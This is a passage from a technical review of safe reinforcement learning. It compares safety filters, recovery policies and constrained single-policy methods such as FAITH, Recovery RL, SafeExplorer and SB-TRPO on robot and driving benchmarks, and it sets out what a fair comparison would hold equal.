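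Removing the filter after training had a much larger effect, reducing the first group's return from 214.1 to 31.2. A correction penalty ten times larger prevented this loss, but the drone still violated its limits without the filter. FAITH's task policy receives no penalty for corrections, so it has no incentive to propose safe actions and the filter has to stay in place. *CBF-RL* (2025) instead trains a G1 humanoid with a control barrier filter so that the policy learns to propose safe actions, then runs the robot without the filter.

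Removing the backup actor's training episodes lowered the double integrator's average safety rate over three runs to 83.87%, with a standard deviation of 27.92 percentage points. Two runs at 100% and one at about 52% would give these figures, so the change may have reduced safety in only one run. The researchers suggest that without these episodes the critic has to judge actions unlike those in its data.

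The random search tested the filter network's contribution by replacing it while keeping the same critic. It compared 1,025 random actions and chose the acceptable one closest to the proposal. It was 18 times slower than the network and less safe on Car-Circle, possibly because it picks actions close to the edge of what the critic accepts, where a small error in the critic can make an unsafe action look safe.

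Reducing the maximum penalty weight to a quarter of its normal value caused the worst failure. The double integrator then stayed safe in only 0.01% of episodes. Its return rose to −208.23, higher than any safe policy can achieve, because the particle crossed the boundary towards the reward. At half the normal weight, it was safe in 99.99% of episodes. The earlier example suggests this sharp change, since the filter's correction falls short of the safe range until the weight is large enough. A task policy trained on reward alone through a weak filter can also learn which proposals get unsafe actions past it.

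FAITH therefore removes the safety penalty from the task policy's training but still needs one to train the filter. This penalty's weight balances the size of a correction against predicted harm, rather than balancing reward against safety directly. The designer still has to choose a maximum weight that suits the units of both. If h were in metres instead of centimetres, the same weight would have a hundredth of the effect.

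### Hardware demonstrations and untested cases

The researchers also ran the controller on a real G1, with boxes marking the protected region. After a light push, the robot regained its balance and stayed clear of the boxes. After a strong push, it fell away from them onto its legs and torso. The lidar updated ten times a second and the controller acted 50 times a second, so the robot used each scan for about five decisions. These were demonstrations, and the researchers did not measure a failure rate or quantify the effects of sensor noise or delays.

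Chen and colleagues found that their improved critic missed only 0.2% of dangerous states on flat ground in simulation but 20% on a real G1, which is a reason for caution about moving to hardware. In the task with flying balls, the share rose from 6% to 31%. FAITH has no formal guarantee to limit such errors, because it relies on a discount, a finite penalty weight and imperfect networks. Its tests also used only flat, fixed outlines of protected regions and did not measure how badly an impact would injure someone.

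The experiments did not compare FAITH with Recovery RL or SEditor. SEditor would be an especially useful comparison because it chooses corrections by their effect on reward value. In SEditor's racing tests, minimising the squared size of the correction, as FAITH does, greatly reduced the return. With a perfect filter, the task policy could eventually avoid this problem by learning to propose the best safe action itself. It has not been tested whether a learned filter also avoids the problem on tasks that need large corrections.

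FAITH also enforces a state-wise limit and, like a shield, cannot allow cost to accumulate up to a set budget. The RCRL paper describes a partial solution that adds the remaining budget to the state and counts a negative balance as a violation. A peak-harm critic could then cap each episode's total cost. This would still be stricter than an expected-cost limit, because low-cost episodes could not offset a high-cost one. The FAITH paper does not test this approach.

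## Benchmarks that compare the approaches side by side

None of the papers on Recovery RL, SEditor and FAITH tested its system against the other two. Recovery RL scored its results by the ratio of successes to violations, while SEditor used a safety-weighted utility. Differences in test conditions could also change a ranking. SEditor used a finer sensor than the standard one and a cost limit 50 times stricter, and Recovery RL started with recorded violations. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than its competitors, which can bias the results. Outside comparisons reduce that bias, but a reimplementation may leave out something the original method needs.

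### Recovery RL without its recorded violations

*SafeRL-Kit*, the driving toolkit from 2022, was an early attempt to run these approaches in one framework. It implements a safety layer, Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method and Feasible Actor-Critic on the same learning algorithm, TD3, with networks of the same size. It also introduces Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO), which trains one policy with a large fixed penalty on predicted cost above the limit.

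In the SpeedLimit task, a car earns reward for driving forward but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 1.5 metres per second. In MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator, the car must reach a series of markers without hitting anything or leaving the road. The goal in both was zero cost. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Method | SpeedLimit: reward | SpeedLimit: cost per episode | MetaDrive: success rate | MetaDrive: cost per episode |
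|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 652 | 76.3 | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | 624 | 187.1 | 78% | 14.2 |
| Lagrangian | 566 | 7.3 | 74% | 9.2 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 632 | 7.8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| EPO | 685 | 5.4 | 73% | 4.3 |

Recovery RL had the highest cost on both tasks. The paper reports violation rates of "around 10%" in SpeedLimit for both Recovery RL and the safety layer, but the table implies higher rates. If episodes ran for the full 500 steps, the car was speeding 15% of the time with the safety layer and 37% of the time with Recovery RL.

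Unlike the published version, this version of Recovery RL had no recorded violations to learn from before training, and Thananjeyan and colleagues had found that the method performed much worse without them. It also used a risk discount of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, so an accurate critic would trigger a takeover up to 229 steps before an inevitable violation, compared with 2 to 8 steps in the original tasks.

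The researchers also let episodes continue after a violation, because the car learned poorly when violations ended them. But they kept the original risk formula, which assigns a risk of 1 to any step with a violation, whatever happens afterwards. If the car is well above the speed limit, braking and accelerating both leave it speeding at the next step, so both have a risk of 1 and the formula doesn't train the recovery policy to brake rather than accelerate. This may explain part of the 37%, although the researchers attribute it to errors in the risk critic. The safety layer also had to start without data collected in advance.

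Later that year, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to six tasks. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation, first for the trained policy and then over all of training.

| Task | Recovery RL | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant with a speed limit | 15.1 / 8.3 | 27.2 / 8.0 |
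| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.1 / 16.6 | 0.0 / 9.1 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 6.2 / 25.1 | 5.8 / 12.2 |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 4.1 / 6.4 | 2.5 / 4.3 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 0.7 / 6.2 | 6.3 / 10.4 |
| Driving | 2.8 / 5.4 | 1.9 / 2.3 |

After training, Recovery RL was safer on the ant and arm tasks, although the ant results varied so much that the difference there may be due to chance. The arm result needs checking because the published table lists the same violation rate and margin of error for the Lagrangian method and the safety layer, which may be a copying mistake. During training, Recovery RL was clearly safer only on the arm task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Recovery RL and the safety layer are comparatively ineffective and that their own Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) works best. Their conclusion about Recovery RL applies mainly to systems that have to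 discover danger for themselves.

Recovery RL's second policy added little computation. Choosing an action took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 for the Lagrangian method and 2.5 for USL, which corrects each action in up to 20 steps.

### GUARD and its "hierarchical" methods

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built *GUARD*, a larger benchmark, and did not test a method of their own on it. It has 72 test setups, and its robots include an ant, a humanoid, a drone and two robot arms. The robots reach goals, push a ball, chase moving targets or keep targets out of a protected area. Some hazards stay still and others, called ghosts, move towards the robot.

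All eight algorithms build on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. One is TRPO with no cost limit. The others aim for zero cost and fall into three groups:

- Lagrangian-based: TRPO-Lagrangian, Feasible Actor-Critic and IPO, which uses a penalty that rises steeply near the limit;
- CPO-based: CPO and PCPO, which first updates the policy for reward and then moves it back towards the limit;
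- hierarchical: the safety layer and USL.

Neither hierarchical method has a learned safety policy, so *GUARD* is evidence about learned action corrections, but not about Recovery RL, SEditor or FAITH.

To compare the groups, Zhao and colleagues divided each algorithm's reward and cost by those of unconstrained TRPO and averaged the results within each group. Lagrangian-based methods were generally the safest, followed by CPO-based methods and then hierarchical methods. The Lagrangian methods often earned less reward, especially with complex robots. This fits the study's cost limit of zero, under which an ordinary λ can rise but never fall.

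The robot arms were an exception, because Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with them while hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety. The safety layer was especially effective with the three-jointed arm and the drone, but its cost rose sharply with the ant, whose movements a linear model predicts poorly. The number of joints alone therefore does not predict the ranking, and Zhao and colleagues found no consistent trend as it increased.

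The overall ranking is less certain than it looks. It comes from only four of the 72 setups, and according to an earlier passage in the same paper, hierarchical methods reduce cost better than CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian methods. The group averages also combine quite different algorithms. For example, IPO had the worst reward and safety of the Lagrangian group. The hierarchical methods also had no safety correction for the first third of training, so they had less time to adapt to it.

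### A recovery policy against single policies in 2026

More recent benchmarks still tend to leave out two-policy systems. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe methods, all of which train a single policy, on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. With a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O, which gradually raises a penalty while the policy exceeds the limit, had the highest reward among them in eight, but stayed within the limit in only 71%.

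*SafeExplorer* (2026) does include a recovery policy in its comparison, but that policy is part of the paper's own method. The method is a version of PPO in which the recovery policy takes over when a walking robot gets too low or tilts too far. It leaves the recovery policy's actions out of the main reward update, but trains the task policy to imitate those that restored balance.

The benchmark compared SafeExplorer with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and a version of Recovery RL adapted to PPO. The adapted version kept action relabelling but replaced the learned risk critic with SafeExplorer's height-and-tilt rule. It also used SafeExplorer's recovery policy, which was trained in advance and then frozen. The table shows the average number of falls during training across ten seeds. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a simulated version of a commercial four-legged robot.

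| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Adapted Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The ranking depends on the robot. PPO-Lagrangian had far fewer falls than the adapted Recovery RL on HalfCheetah and Ant, but about seven times as many on Go1. On Ant, the recovery policy restored balance in only 70% to 91% of attempts, compared with at least 97% on the other robots. The task policy kept returning to dangerous positions without learning to avoid them. It finished with a reward of 76, compared with 1,530 for PPO-Lagrangian and 2,698 for SafeExplorer.

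These counts omit falls while the recovery policy was learning. Without those falls, SafeExplorer had 21 to 255 times fewer falls than unprotected PPO. When all of them are added to a single training run, the reductions are 21.3 times on HalfCheetah, 2.0 on Ant and 2.8 on Go1, which implies totals of roughly 180, 19,000 and 6,200 falls. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian would then have far fewer falls than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, but SafeExplorer would keep its lead on Go1. The adapted Recovery RL, with about 7,200 falls, would also still have fewer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Go1. Reusing the recovery policy would spread the falls from its training over several tasks, but a designer who needs only one task has to count them all towards that task.

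### A single policy with a cost limit of zero

Two-policy systems should also be compared with the best current single policies. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, December 2025) introduced a single-policy method for tasks where any violation is unacceptable. Whenever CPO can't meet the cost limit, it uses the entire update to reduce cost, which can produce a safe policy that does almost nothing useful. SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, normally 75%, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward.

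It does this by mixing two updates. Suppose the best update for safety would lower cost by 2, while the best update for reward would raise it by 1. The required reduction is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If μ is the weight on the safety update, then

−2μ + (1 − μ) = −1.5, which gives μ = 5/6.

The policy therefore moves five sixths of the way along the safety update and one sixth along the reward update. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method converges to zero cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost. The proof assumes that the problem has finitely many states and actions and that a zero-cost policy exists. The neural network version has no such guarantee.

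The experiment compares a method that has a separate safety policy with ten single-policy methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost limit of zero. Each method had five seeds and 20 million steps. The table gives the "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero, followed by the percentage of episodes with no violation.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
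|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 99% | 7.5 / 86% | 11 / 81% | 0.96 / 99% |
| Point Push | 0.33 / 79% | −0.29 / 59% | −0.49 / 78% | −1.2 / 77% |
| Point Goal | 1.6 / 68% | 1.3 / 47% | 0.09 / 79% | −1.3 / 86% |
| Car Goal | 1.4 / 66% | 1.2 / 45% | 0.23 / 75% | −0.73 / 82% |
| Hopper with a speed limit | 860 / 100% | 510 / 58% | 72 / 60% | 880 / 100% |

SB-TRPO combined safety and reward better than most of the other methods, but about a third of its episodes on the two Goal tasks contained a violation. Its average cost on Point Goal was 18, which is within the usual Safety-Gymnasium limit of 25, but the unsafe episodes averaged about 56. Wagner and colleagues recommend using their method together with safeguards during deployment, so they do not present it as a substitute for a filter. They did not test a two-policy system, and they leave safety during training outside the scope of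 their work.

### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would give every method the same type of limit and judge each one by that limit. For a state-wise limit, the main measure should be the share of episodes without a violation, because an average can hide many unsafe episodes. For an expected-cost limit, the test should compare rewards at similar actual costs. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15, the baselines became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward, so the effect of a looser limit depends on the task.

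The methods also need equal prior data and knowledge. If Recovery RL starts with recorded violations, a Lagrangian method should be able to train its cost critic on the same recordings, as it could in the original Recovery RL tests. The total environment steps and violations should include those needed to collect the data and train any backup policy. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, the backup policy took far longer to train than the task policies. Knowledge of the dynamics can also give a competing method an advantage, as Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge about the earlier shield in their comparison.

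The single policy should have as much network capacity as the two policies combined, as in SEditor's comparison with a doubled network. Both designs should also use the same underlying algorithm and sensors. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see only images, safety methods built on TRPO met the limit but consistently earned less reward than the same methods built on PPO. Plain TRPO also earned less than plain PPO, so the gap did not come from the safety methods.

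Tuning the methods equally matters just as much. Tomilin and colleagues lowered a general PPO setting, which controls how far an update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. On a pushing task, this raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS.

To find out whether a second policy helps, researchers would also have to add it without changing anything else. Shithil and Liu came close to this kind of test on a narrower question, changing only the risk critic and the switching rule. To test separation in the same way, researchers would compare one policy with two, using the same data, critics and cost limit, and report violations during and after training.

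Such a test would need enough runs to tell the methods apart. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed only slowly after that. FAITH's tests on the double integrator and the simulated car used three seeds.
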